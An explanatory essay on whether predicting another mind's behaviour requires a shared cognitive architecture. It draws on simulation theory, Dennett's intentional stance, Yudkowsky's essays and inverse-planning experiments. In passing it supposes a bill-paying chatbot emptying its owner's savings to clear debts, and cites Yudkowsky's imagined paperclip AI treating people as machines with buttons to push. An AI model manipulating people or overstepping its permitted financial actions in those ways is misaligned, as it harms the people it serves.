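# Whether predicting another mind's behaviour requires shared cognitive architecture

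## What does it mean to predict a mind, and to share its architecture?

People predict one another partly by using their own minds as a guide. When a friend misses her train home, most people who know her can guess that she will swear, look up the next departure and message whoever is waiting for her. They don't need an explicit theory of psychology to do this, because they can ask what they would do in her place and then correct for what they know of her. Suppose instead that the friend gives a chatbot access to her bank account, with software that turns certain lines of its text into payments, and asks it to sort out her bills. It might pay the oldest bill first, query a charge, or empty the savings account to clear a debt. Her friends can still ask what they would do, but it is much less clear how well the answer predicts what the chatbot will do, since it has no body, no rent to pay and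 nothing in its history that resembles a childhood.

In this report, the observer is the mind that does the predicting, and the target is the mind it tries to predict. The dispute is over whether the observer has to be built like the target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes two accounts of how people predict each other. In one, they apply a theory of how minds work. In the other, called simulation, they use their own minds as models of the other person's. Resemblance between observer and target matters most obviously to simulation.

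The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes radical doubt about whether other people have minds at all from ordinary doubt about what someone else is thinking or feeling. Prediction concerns the ordinary doubt, since an observer can be right or wrong about a chatbot's next payment whether or not the chatbot has any experiences.

### What an observer may try to predict

"Predicting a mind" covers tasks of very different difficulty. An observer may try to predict a single act, such as the friend taking the 18:40. A railway company needs the distribution of acts instead, such as how many in a thousand stranded passengers will wait and how many will leave the station. Predicting the distribution often makes more sense with chatbots too, since most of them generate text partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. An observer can also predict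 a final outcome without knowing the route to it, for instance that the friend will sleep in her own bed tonight.

An observer can also try to predict the reasoning behind an act. Two chatbots may both refuse to pay a suspicious invoice, one because the sum is unusually large and the other because the payee's name resembles one from a known fraud. An observer who predicted both refusals but got the reasons wrong would mispredict how the chatbots handle a large invoice from an honest plumber. Skill at one of these tasks need not carry over to another. The railway company may know its percentages to a decimal place and still be unable to predict what a particular passenger will do.

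A raw accuracy figure means little until one compares it with a baseline, the score that an observer could get with no insight into the target. Take some invented numbers. Of 100 people who miss a train, 70 wait for the next one, 20 take a taxi and 10 give up and stay in town. Someone who always guesses "wait" is right 70% of the time. An observer with 72% accuracy has therefore removed only 2 of the 30 errors that the lazy rule leaves, while an observer with 85% has removed half of them. As a formula, with accuracy *a* and baseline *b*:

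skill = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

which gives about 0.07 for the first observer and 0.5 for the other. The baseline matters especially where resemblance is at issue. A person who would wait for the next train herself, and who assumes that everyone is like her, also scores 70%. That is projection, the attributing of one's own choices to the target whether or not the target shares them, and here it earns a respectable score only because her own choice happens to be the common one.

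Forecasts that assign a probability to each option need a different score. A standard one is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score very badly. An observer who gives 70%, 20% and 10% to the three options in every case averages 0.80, while one who spreads the probability evenly scores 1.10. An observer who knew the travellers well enough to put 90% each time on what they did would score only 0.11.

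### Ways in which two minds can be alike

A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation by which a mind turns inputs, memories and goals into behaviour. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, include the memories that store an agent's beliefs and goals, the form in which those memories represent things, and the processes that use and change them. They exclude the beliefs themselves, which can change from day to day. They compare this to a building, where the rooms and roof are part of the architecture but the furniture is not. They add that some buildings have built-in shelves, and theorists of the mind likewise differ on how much to treat as fixed.

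Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, also distinguish the architecture from the physical material that implements it, since many different materials could have the same organisation. They hold that architecture alone does not determine behaviour, which also depends heavily on the person's goals, the task and what the person knows. If an architecture served these perfectly, anyone who knew the goals, the task and the knowledge could work out the behaviour without knowing the architecture. Its effects become visible where it serves them imperfectly, as in slow responses, lapses of memory, slips of the tongue, perceptual illusions and irrational choices. If Newell and colleagues are right, a shared architecture should help an observer most in predicting the target's mistakes, and least where the target simply does the sensible thing.

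Two minds may be alike in their physical make-up, in how they organise their processing, in their emotions and goals, in their beliefs and culture, or in the data from which they learned. They can be alike in some of these ways and differ in others. Strangers from different continents may disagree about almost everything and still have the same kind of brain. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose arguments appear in much of this debate, they also share the basic emotions. Yudkowsky (2006) cites the evolutionary psychologists' view that complex mental machinery must be universal in the species, and says that people in every known culture feel joy, anger and fear and show them with the same facial expressions. The friend and her chatbot are alike in nearly the opposite ways. The chatbot runs on computer chips, but it has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing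 and can produce her culture's opinions on tipping and overdrafts on request. Two chatbots from rival companies may have similar hardware and have learned from much the same text, and still pursue different goals when given access to a bank account.

A lack of one kind of likeness between minds does not establish a lack of another. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) argues that ChatGPT has no emotions, beliefs, values or interests, and so no point of view for a human to take up. Some of her support comes from ChatGPT's own reports about itself, which are weak evidence either way. Even if all her premises are true, her conclusion is about empathy. Someone who could not empathise with ChatGPT at all might still predict its replies quite well from long experience of them.

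### Three claims, and what would count against each

The strongest position, the necessity claim, is that an observer can predict a target's behaviour only if the two share a cognitive architecture. Yudkowsky comes close to it in *Sympathetic Minds* (Read the Sequences). He argues that brains are so complex that people who studied them as they study gravity or cars, by watching the parts and building a theory from nothing, would not find good hypotheses within their lifetimes. People can still predict one another, he argues, because each has a brain very similar to the one they are trying to explain. They can put their own brain into a similar state and observe what it does, which he calls empathic inference.

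But later in the same essay, he calls empathy the human way of predicting minds and says that other ways are possible. An AI could build a separate model of a person that runs on different algorithms, without imagining itself in that person's place. His necessity claim therefore applies only to human observers, and it rests on what they are able to think up rather than on the nature of prediction. The wording is milder still in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots). There, the shared structure of human brains gives people a "shortcut" to predicting each other, which implies that prediction is possible in principle without it.

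One observer that repeatedly beats the baseline despite having a different architecture would refute the universal version. The test situations must differ from those in the observer's records, or a defender can reply that it merely looked up the answer. Researchers must also define what counts as the same architecture before they see the results. Otherwise, a defender can take any success by a dissimilar observer as proof that it was similar after all. An AI that predicts people would not refute Yudkowsky's restricted version. Evidence against that version would have to come from humans predicting a mind unlike their own without using themselves as the model.

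Philosophers have had a similar dispute about what justifies belief in other minds. John Stuart Mill inferred that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and behave as he does when he feels something. Robert Pargetter replied in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that mental states are the best explanation of what others do, much as electrons are the best explanation of certain measurements. This inference does not require others to resemble oneself, so it extends to creatures that think and feel quite differently. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour alone is too little evidence for the inference, and that people who make it tacitly rely on what they know of their own minds. The dispute was about justification, not accuracy, but Melnyk's objection is also relevant to prediction, because an observer who claims to use only theory may be relying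 on resemblance without noticing.

The weaker advantage claim is that dissimilar observers can predict a mind's behaviour, but a similar observer predicts it better from the same evidence. A fair test must also equalise general ability, or at least adjust for it, because a more capable dissimilar observer may outperform a less capable similar one for reasons unrelated to architecture. One way to adjust for ability is to have both observers predict both kinds of target. For example, a chatbot might predict other chatbots with 80% accuracy and people with 75%, while a person given the same evidence predicts those chatbots with 70% accuracy and those people with 73%. The chatbot is more accurate on both, but its lead shrinks from ten percentage points on chatbots to two on people, as one would expect if similarity helped each observer predict its own kind. A lead that stayed the same or grew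 when the targets were human would count against the advantage claim.

A separate claim, about AI systems only, is that knowing how a system was trained is enough to predict what it will do. If that were true, builders could predict a system's behaviour from its training records, and its resemblance to them would hardly matter. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects a popular form of the claim, which it attributes to some experts, that science must understand what goes on inside an AI because scientists built it. The interesting version of the claim is that builders can say what a system will do before they make it and try it out. Without that condition the claim is close to trivial, since anyone with the same code, data, machines and random numbers could repeat the training, run the copy and watch. It would count against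 the interesting version if builders with full access to the training process wrote down their forecasts and were wrong about behaviour that mattered. How much it would count depends on the kind of prediction, since one can foresee a system's average performance and miss a particular act.

### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a very long calculation. Text or images go in as numbers, the network multiplies and adds these in many successive layers, and other numbers come out. Engineers choose how many layers there are and what feeds into what, but not the multipliers, called weights, of which a large model has many billions. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

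Training needs data and a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. For a language model, the data is text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is −ln *p*, the same formula used to score a forecaster of stranded travellers. Suppose the text reads "she missed her train" and the network is shown the first three words. If it gives "train" a probability of 2%, the loss on that word is 3.9. If it gives 50%, the loss is 0.7.

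Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight, a program computes the slope, that is, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with a step size of 0.01 the program lowers the weight by 0.02. It adjusts all the weights at once, then repeats the process an enormous number of times on more text. Each step uses a small random batch because going through all the data every time would take far too long. A chapter in a Manning textbook describes the method as greedy and local. It follows the slope at the current weights and can settle at a point where the loss is not the lowest possible, but it still works remarkably well.

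This stage, called pre-training, produces a system that continues text. In *Large Language Models explained briefly*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) describe how to turn that system into a chatbot. Developers give the model a film script in which a person asks an AI assistant a question and the assistant's reply is missing. The model predicts the first word of the reply, and they add that word to the script and repeat the process until the reply is complete. Developers usually also train the model on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of, say, following it with another question.

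Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from human raters, a check on whether a mathematical answer is correct, or another AI model's judgement. For the chatbot with the bank account, developers might reward every practice run in which the bills end up paid. They would not need to show it the right sequence of payments, and they could not tell from the reward alone which sequence it had come to favour.

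Engineers use "architecture" to mean the layout of a network, which is narrower than what cognitive scientists mean by the term. Two models with identical layouts can behave quite differently because their weights differ. In the broader sense, the weights seem to be part of the architecture too, at least in a system whose weights stay fixed once people are using it. But the same weights also hold what the model has learned about subjects such as trains and overdrafts, so its architecture and its knowledge are not stored separately. Langley and colleagues and Newell and colleagues both set neural networks aside in their surveys, and neither group specifies where architecture ends and learned knowledge begins. "Shares an architecture" is therefore vaguer when applied to two AI models than to two people.

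The people who build a language model know its training program best, which is ordinary, readable code. The system that answers users is the large set of numbers that the program produces. Knowing how training produced those numbers is different from knowing how they work, as Martin Wattenberg of Harvard suggests in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) when he compares building a model to growing a tomato plant from seed.

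## How can one mind serve as a model of another?

People can predict what a friend will do without knowing how her brain works. Since the 1980s, several philosophers have argued that they do it by using their own brain, which is of the same kind, as a model of hers, much as an engineer uses a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. One of their examples comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who reported in 1982 that they had asked people about two imaginary travellers. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport to catch different flights, both due to leave at the same time. A traffic jam holds them up, and they arrive 30 minutes after the scheduled departure. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked which man was more upset.

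Of the people who answered, 96% said Mr Tees would be more upset. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used the case in *Interpretation psychologized* (1989) to argue for simulation. Hardly anyone could state a psychological law that gives the answer, but it is easy to imagine missing each flight and notice which is worse. The 96% figure measures how far the respondents agreed, not how accurate they were. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), Stich and Nichols said they knew of no one who had tested whether travellers like Mr Tees really are more upset, though they suspected that the respondents were right.

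### From pretend beliefs to a prediction

The standard picture of how simulation would work comes largely from two critics of simulation theory, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols. Goldman later reprinted their diagram of it from *Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols 1992). Stich and Nichols start with an ordinary decision. A person has beliefs, some from perception and some from inference, and desires, some from the state of her body and others from plans already under way. A decision-making system uses these to produce a decision, and another system turns the decision into movement.

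To predict someone else's decision, the observer disconnects her own decision-making from her movements, so that she won't act on the result. She then feeds in pretend versions of the beliefs and desires she supposes the other person has. Her decision-making system works on them as it would on real ones, and she takes the outcome as her prediction. Suppose that she would take a taxi if she missed her train, but knows that her friend, who is short of money, thinks another train leaves in 20 minutes. She pretends to be short of money and to believe in the later train, decides within the pretence to wait, and predicts that her friend will wait. She may not notice herself doing any of this. She can also use the procedure to predict her own behaviour, for instance what she would do if she believed there was a burglar in the basement.

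According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), modern simulation theory dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". Both attacked the theory-theory, the view that people predict one another by applying a body of mostly unconscious knowledge about minds. This knowledge might include the law that people who want an outcome, and believe an action will bring it about, will decide on that action unless something interferes. Gordon thought it wasteful to suppose that people store such laws, since anyone who can make decisions already has a system that conforms to them. Stich and Nichols replied that using this system to predict others requires extra machinery to supply the pretend inputs and interpret the output as a prediction. People must have some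 way of applying stored knowledge in any case, because they can predict how a thrown ball will move, and nobody uses their decision-making system for that. So it isn't obvious which theory is simpler overall.

Gordon and Goldman disagree about the last step. In Goldman's version, the observer imitates Mr Tees's annoyance in herself, looks inward to classify it, and then attributes a state of that kind to him. Gordon thinks she does not need to look inward. She can imagine being Mr Tees, so that "I" refers to him, rather than imagining herself at his departure gate. To find out whether he believes that his plane has gone, she asks, from his position, whether it has gone. Gordon's version requires her to change the inputs more thoroughly, but in both versions her own mind processes them.

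### What has to match

One mind can model another if the two match in the relevant respects, just as a model aircraft in a wind tunnel must have the real one's shape but not its paint. Stich and Nichols, setting out Gordon and Goldman's view, give two conditions for simulation. The process that drives the simulation must resemble the target's own, and the observer's pretend beliefs and desires must be close to the target's real ones. If both conditions hold, the observer will often reach the same decision as the target, even if she doesn't know why either of them reaches it. If the processes differ, then even with perfect pretending she will work out, perhaps correctly, only what someone with her own mind would do in the target's situation.

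She can adjust the inputs, for example by pretending to want a cigarette or to believe that the last train has gone, if she knows or guesses that the target does. But she can only run her own decision-making process on them. Simulation therefore requires shared architecture but not shared opinions or tastes, and only the parts of the architecture used in a given case need to be shared. Two people who reason alike but differ in colour vision should be able to simulate each other's tax planning, though they may have more trouble simulating each other's choice of curtains.

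People often fail to adjust the inputs. Gordon suggests that they pretend as little as they can, relying on their own view of the world until something in the other person's behaviour doesn't fit. They also have to keep their own beliefs and wishes out of the simulation, which is hard. Those who do this badly should make egocentric errors, such as assuming that other people know what they know. These errors are common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as evidence for simulation theory.

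Egocentric errors are weaker evidence of simulation than they look, because someone who used only a theory could make the same mistakes. Stich and Nichols imagine Nichols predicting whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton, then in office, were to die. Even if Nichols has a complete theory of how people draw inferences, he must still supply the premise that Al Gore is vice-president. He has never discussed this with Stich, so he assumes Stich shares his belief. If Stich were wrong about who held the office, Nichols would make an egocentric error without having simulated anything.

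### Dennett's suspension bridge

Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation really differs from using a theory. He wrote in 1987 that if he makes believe he is a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics. He asked why making believe that he has another person's beliefs should be any different. Someone who thinks that no bridge can bear more than its own weight will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant. The real bridge might hold, but imagining it could not correct the mistake.

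Heal and Goldman accepted the point about bridges. An observer who tries to simulate something radically unlike herself must let a theory guide her, which makes the simulation theory-driven. If the target is relevantly like her, she can rely on her own mind, which will pass through much the same states as the target's whether or not she understands them. This simulation is process-driven, and Dennett's objection doesn't apply to it. The two kinds of simulation could produce the same result but differ in how the observer reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rosanna, an imaginary character who knows so much about vision that she can construct a mental image of a yellow banana by reasoning alone. Most people form the image by reusing the visual system with which they see bananas. The philosopher Susan Hurley held that this reuse is what makes something a simulation,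 so on her view Rosanna isn't simulating, however good her image is.

Frank Jackson tried to revive the objection in 1999. He argued that an observer who relies on being similar to the target must assume that human beings are psychologically similar, which is already a piece of theory. One reply is that the similarity has to exist but the observer doesn't have to know about it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows chemistry. This seems right as an explanation of why some simulations succeed, but it doesn't help an observer decide when to trust one. To predict what a cousin or a chatbot would do with access to someone else's bank account, she can ask what she would do herself. An answer will come to mind in both cases, so she can't judge from that alone whether the target is similar enough to her.

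If, as Heal and Goldman concede, a theory can guide the simulation of something quite unlike the observer, then a good enough theory could make that simulation accurate. Their defence of simulation therefore does not support the claim that prediction requires shared cognitive architecture.

### Errors that simulation should not produce

If a model aircraft shares a quirk with the real one, the quirk will appear in the wind tunnel even if no engineer knows of it, whereas someone calculating from a textbook will miss it. Stich and Nichols turned this contrast into a test of how people predict one another. If people do it by simulation, their ignorance of psychology should not cause errors, because their own minds will reproduce the other person's quirks, but if they use a theory, they will go wrong wherever the theory has a gap.

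Social psychologists had already documented many quirks. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical garments and strongly preferred those on the right of the display. Few people who imagine themselves in the shop expect this, and the shoppers themselves denied it. In another, people bought one-dollar lottery tickets and later received an offer to sell them back. Buyers who were handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich described the lottery to several large undergraduate classes, and almost nobody predicted the result.

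Stich and Nichols's other case concerns beliefs that persist after the evidence for them is discredited. Experimenters convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that the evidence for this was bogus. The belief persisted, even more strongly in onlookers who had watched both the deception and the explanation. A generation of social psychologists had deceived their subjects, confident that explaining the deception afterwards would undo its effects.

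A student who hears about a lottery in a lecture may not imagine the buyer's situation accurately, so later experiments tried to make this easier. In one, viewers watched a video in which the buyer either chose his ticket or was given it. The two videos were otherwise identical, and viewers weren't told that this detail mattered. Those who saw him choose did not predict a higher selling price. Loewenstein and Adler let people examine a mug and predict what they would sell it for if it were theirs. Shortly afterwards, the experimenters gave them an identical mug and offered to buy it back, and people asked for more than they had predicted. Kühberger and colleagues have questioned whether the original lottery result can be replicated, but the mug experiment doesn't depend on it. The mug experiment is also an unusually clean test because observer and target were the same person a short time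 apart, so a difference in architecture can't explain the error.

Heal replied in 1996 that simulation is less secure against error than Stich and Nichols had supposed. Ignorance can't spoil a simulation that runs as it should, but false beliefs can. They may cause the observer to pretend the wrong things at the start, or put her in a mood that distorts her thinking. They may also persuade her to discard a correct result. For example, if the target's friend has told her that he is sure to take a job, she may ignore a simulation in which he turns it down. Stich and Nichols accepted all this. But neither they nor Heal thought it explained the failures with the tickets and mugs, and they knew of no false belief that could plausibly have misled so many people.

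Heal's other reply was to limit what simulation can do. She proposed that pretend beliefs and desires lead to whatever follows from them rationally or intelligibly, but don't set off the irrational processes that make a mug seem more valuable once one owns it. Stich and Nichols objected that she was stretching the word "rational" to fit the results. Mr Tees and Mr Crane have both missed their flights and neither could have prevented it, so Mr Tees has no better reason to be upset, yet people confidently predict that he will be more upset than Mr Crane. In Stich and Nichols's informal trials, people also predicted a well-known error about probability. Most subjects who are told of a bright woman with a history of political activism judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible.

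Stich and Nichols recommended keeping Heal's restriction but dropping the appeal to rationality. Some mental processes respond to pretend inputs and others only to real ones, and psychologists will have to find out which. This makes simulation theory more plausible but harder to test, since its defenders can explain any failure by saying that the process involved doesn't respond to pretend inputs. Theory-theorists can equally say that the unconscious theory is missing a law. To test between the two theories, Stich and Nichols suggested studying people whose own decision-making is damaged. If simulation theory is right, their predictions about other people should be impaired in a similar way.

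Whichever account is right, a shared architecture is not enough for accurate prediction. Newell and colleagues claimed that architecture is visible mainly in imperfect behaviour, which suggested that sharing one should help an observer most in predicting a target's mistakes. The mug and suicide-note studies suggest that it helps only with mistakes the observer can reproduce by pretending to be in the target's situation.

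An experiment with children is harder for simulation theorists to explain. Heinz Wimmer and colleagues had a child and another person look into a container that held only one kind of sweet, such as chocolate nuts. An experimenter then moved one sweet into an opaque bag while one of them couldn't see, but told that person about the move. When four-year-olds were the ones who couldn't see, they worked out what was in the bag. When the other person couldn't see, most of them said that she didn't know what was in it. These children understood that people learn things by looking and by being told, so they had everything they needed for a simulation, yet they gave an answer that their own minds would not have produced. Stich and Nichols conclude that the children had learned the law that seeing leads to knowing, but not yet the law that inference does too. Inference is about as rational as a mental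 process can be, so Heal's restriction doesn't exempt this case.

### Thinking about the same subject matter

Heal's claim about simulation is narrower than Goldman's. She confines it to thinking in which one state with a content leads intelligibly to another. Suppose someone wants sushi and believes she can order it by telephoning a certain restaurant. An observer can take on that desire and belief, think about how to get some sushi, and predict the call. The observer thinks about restaurants and telephones, and needs no views about how the other person's mind works. If the other person has taken a drug, such thinking won't reveal its effects, and the observer needs information about the drug. Within these limits, Heal holds that simulation must play a substantial part in how people understand one another, and she thinks philosophers can establish this without experiments.

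Heal's kind of simulation may require very little resemblance. Stich and Nichols describe Stich trying to predict what Nichols will believe when he adds 123, 456 and 789. Stich does the sum himself, gets 1,368, and predicts that Nichols will get it too. They accept this method, which involves no pretending, and Heal uses a similar example. But Stich could have made the same prediction with a pocket calculator, which resembles Nichols only in giving the right answer. When a question has a right answer and the target is good at finding it, the observer needs competence in the subject more than likeness to the target. Such prediction comes close to assuming that the target is rational. Likeness becomes important when the target relies on short cuts and habits, which Heal also counts as intelligible, or is more upset at missing a plane by five minutes than by thirty.

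According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, last revised in 2017, most researchers think that people use both theory and simulation, but the evidence doesn't settle how much each contributes. In a 2003 book, Nichols and Stich gave theory the central role and used simulation to supplement it. Goldman and Heal do the reverse. An observer could even use both methods in a single prediction, by simulating what the target will come to believe and then applying a theory to predict what she will do as a result.

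Some of the evidence for a mixture comes from Huntington's disease. The disease makes it hard for patients to feel disgust and to recognise it in other people's faces, although they can still see the faces and know what disgust is. One would expect this if people read the expression by reproducing the feeling. But the patients can still attribute disgust from other things they see. The philosopher Luca Barlassina therefore proposed that simulation accounts for only part of the ability to attribute disgust.

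### Yudkowsky's empathic inference

Yudkowsky's argument for empathic inference amounts to an argument for process-driven simulation, and its main premise is that the brain is complex. In *Humans in Funny Suits* (Read the Sequences), he first argues that the only minds human ancestors had to model in detail worked more or less like their own, so people evolved to predict others by asking what they themselves would do in the same situation.

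He expects readers to object that they don't assume others are just like them, but allow for different moods, beliefs and personalities. He answers that these allowances are small compared with what the observer leaves unadjusted. She doesn't model the other brain neuron by neuron, and she has no general understanding of how brains work. Nobody can build a brain, he writes, or even write a computer program that predicts people as well as people do. Her own brain has to imitate the other one using machinery she doesn't understand.

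Yudkowsky argues that such imitation fails when the target has emotions that the observer has never felt, or lacks ones that she would feel. A person told to imagine an alien from a world with four dimensions of space can't see as the alien sees, because her visual cortex won't rearrange itself. An alien with no sense of humour wouldn't understand why people watch the Marx Brothers. Imitation also fails for processes that produce complex results with no emotions at all, such as natural selection. He says that much of the progress in biology since the 1960s consisted of getting biologists to stop thinking of natural selection as if it were a person.

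Simulation theorists could accept most of this, because an observer who lacks an emotion lacks part of the simulation process. But such an observer may still be able to predict what the emotion leads to. The patients with Huntington's disease could attribute disgust to others without the usual help from their own. They had presumably felt disgust often before they fell ill, though, whereas a human observing aliens would never have felt the aliens' emotions.

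The argument also applies only to human observers, since in *Sympathetic Minds*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky allows that an AI could predict people without empathy. He argues that a human brain can't quickly reassign its parts, whereas a computer can switch its resources freely between tasks and so keep its model of another mind separate from its own thinking. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has to bargain with people for them. It could treat people as machines with buttons and learn which actions make them helpful, without sharing any of their feelings.

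Even for humans, the complexity of the brain doesn't show that prediction requires simulation. An observer can predict an act without understanding the whole brain that produces it. For example, someone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer that he is happy now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such rules have exceptions, which people may notice by putting themselves in Jimmy's place. That would make simulation most useful in unfamiliar situations, but not the only method.

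Each observer also does not have to build her theory from nothing. When Stich and Nichols were writing, linguists had worked for three decades without producing a good grammar of any natural language, although young children master one in a few years. Stich and Nichols infer that children get a great deal of help with language from natural selection, through innate knowledge or special ways of learning, and think the same is probably true of psychology. If so, our inability to write down a theory that predicts people well is poor evidence that nobody has one. Yudkowsky's warning about aliens would still hold, because a theory inherited from ancestors who met only other humans would probably fail on an alien too.

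Without imitation, people would have to use the slower method of observing the alien and testing hypotheses about it. Yudkowsky's own example of natural selection suggests that this can work. By his account, biologists learned to stop reasoning about evolution as if it were human because they had overwhelming experimental evidence and clear mathematics. Natural selection isn't a mind, and its principles may be much simpler than a brain's, so the biologists' success doesn't guarantee that people could do the same with an alien or a chatbot. But it does weaken the claim that humans can understand a complex process only by imitating it. Yudkowsky's argument supports the more modest claim that imitation is a shortcut humans can use on minds like their own, and that without it they may need many experiments to learn what they could otherwise have guessed.

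## Can a mind be predicted from its goals alone?

An observer who can't imitate a target may still know what it wants. If a stranger is running down a platform towards a train whose doors are closing, anyone can predict that he will try to get on, without knowing how his brain works. Daniel Dennett held that people predict one another all the time by assuming that the other person will do the sensible thing. If that assumption is enough, the observer needs to know the target's goals and circumstances, and it hardly matters whether their minds are built alike.

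### Assuming that the target is rational

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes predicting behaviour by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the target as a rational agent. The observer works out what the target ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, she assumes it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. If the target is a person, she also assumes the usual human desires, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. False beliefs and odd desires need a special explanation, such as the target having been misinformed by someone it trusts. She starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate where the target falls short.

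Dennett contrasts prediction from goals with two other methods. A physicist could in principle predict an alarm clock from the behaviour of its parts, which he calls the physical stance. Most people take the design stance and expect the clock to ring at the time on its dial, because clocks are designed to do that. The design stance fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. A chess computer is too complicated for most of its opponents to predict either way, but they can expect it not to take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

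Dennett argues that the intentional stance, which treats something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, deserves credit only where it predicts more than people already knew. Almost anything can be described as rational after the event. For example, saying that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there predicts nothing new. But he thinks the stance often does improve prediction. In a typical chess position, assuming that a player wants to win narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. Someone who knows a stock trader's aims can't predict exactly what she will buy and sell, but may be confident that she won't buy shares in utilities today.

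Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires requires no knowledge of how the target works inside. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) recounts Dennett's example of two robots that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's. Sally gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them quite differently, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett holds that the beliefs and desires we assign to Mary will predict the actions of all three equally well. This fits Newell and colleagues' claim that architecture shows up mainly where behaviour is imperfect. An observer who only wants to predict what Mary will do when she is thinking clearly can therefore ignore both Mary's architecture and their own.

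### Predicting the result without the moves

An observer can sometimes predict what a target's actions will lead to without being able to predict any of the actions. Yudkowsky's example in *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences) is a game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and his guess for either player's next move would be whichever move he himself thinks best. He still expects Kasparov to win, which is a real prediction because a draw or a loss would prove it wrong.

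He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't say which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take a different route. To predict this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads.

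A passenger can be confident that a driver will reach the airport without being able to predict each turn. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins, which aren't intelligent, are predictable in the same way, since nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin but about half the tosses in a long run will be heads. However, a driver will find another road if roadworks block the way, whereas if someone bends the coin, later tosses do nothing to restore the balance. The passenger's confidence depends on the driver's ability to get around obstacles that neither of them has foreseen.

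This kind of prediction works best when the observer already knows the goal and the target is good at reaching it. The rules of chess define winning, and the friend has presumably said where he is going. It also leaves out what the target does on the way. Suppose the owner of the chatbot with access to her bank account knows that its goal is to clear her debts and that it is good at this. She can predict from this that the debts will disappear, but not whether the chatbot will empty her savings to pay them.

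### Working back from acts to goals

If the observer doesn't know the goal, she may be able to infer it from what the target has done so far. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Planning takes an agent from a goal to a series of acts. Inverse planning takes an observer from the acts back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

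P(goal | acts, surroundings) ∝ P(acts | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is the probability the observer gave each goal before she saw the target act. The term before it is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as the target did, which the model calculates by assuming that agents are roughly rational. Each step towards the goal carries a small penalty, so the agent tends to take the shortest route, and one parameter sets how reliably it chooses the best step.

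Suppose that a stranded passenger leaves the station for either the taxi rank or the bus stop, and that an observer thinks the two equally likely. A passenger who wants a taxi turns left at the first corner with probability 0.9, and one who wants a bus does so with probability 0.2. The passenger turns left. The probability that she wants a taxi is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

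To predict the next act, the observer can multiply the act's probability under each goal by the new probability of that goal, then add the results. If the same figures apply at the second corner, the probability of another left turn is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77, up from 0.55 before the first turn.

Baker and colleagues tested the model against the judgements of volunteers from a pool at MIT. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. They took into account what the dot could have done but didn't. If it went around a wall with a gap in it, they thought it less likely to be heading for the place it could have reached faster through the gap. The best version of the model, which allowed the dot to change its goal on the way, correlated with their ratings at 0.97. A simple rule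 based only on the dot's latest step did almost as well, at 0.96. In the second experiment, people judged the dot's earlier goals after seeing its whole path, and the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

In the third experiment, 23 people saw one or more paths and then judged which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point. The version of the model that allowed the dot to visit somewhere on its way to the final goal matched their judgements best, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.54 for the simple rule and −0.03, no better than chance, for the version with a single fixed goal.

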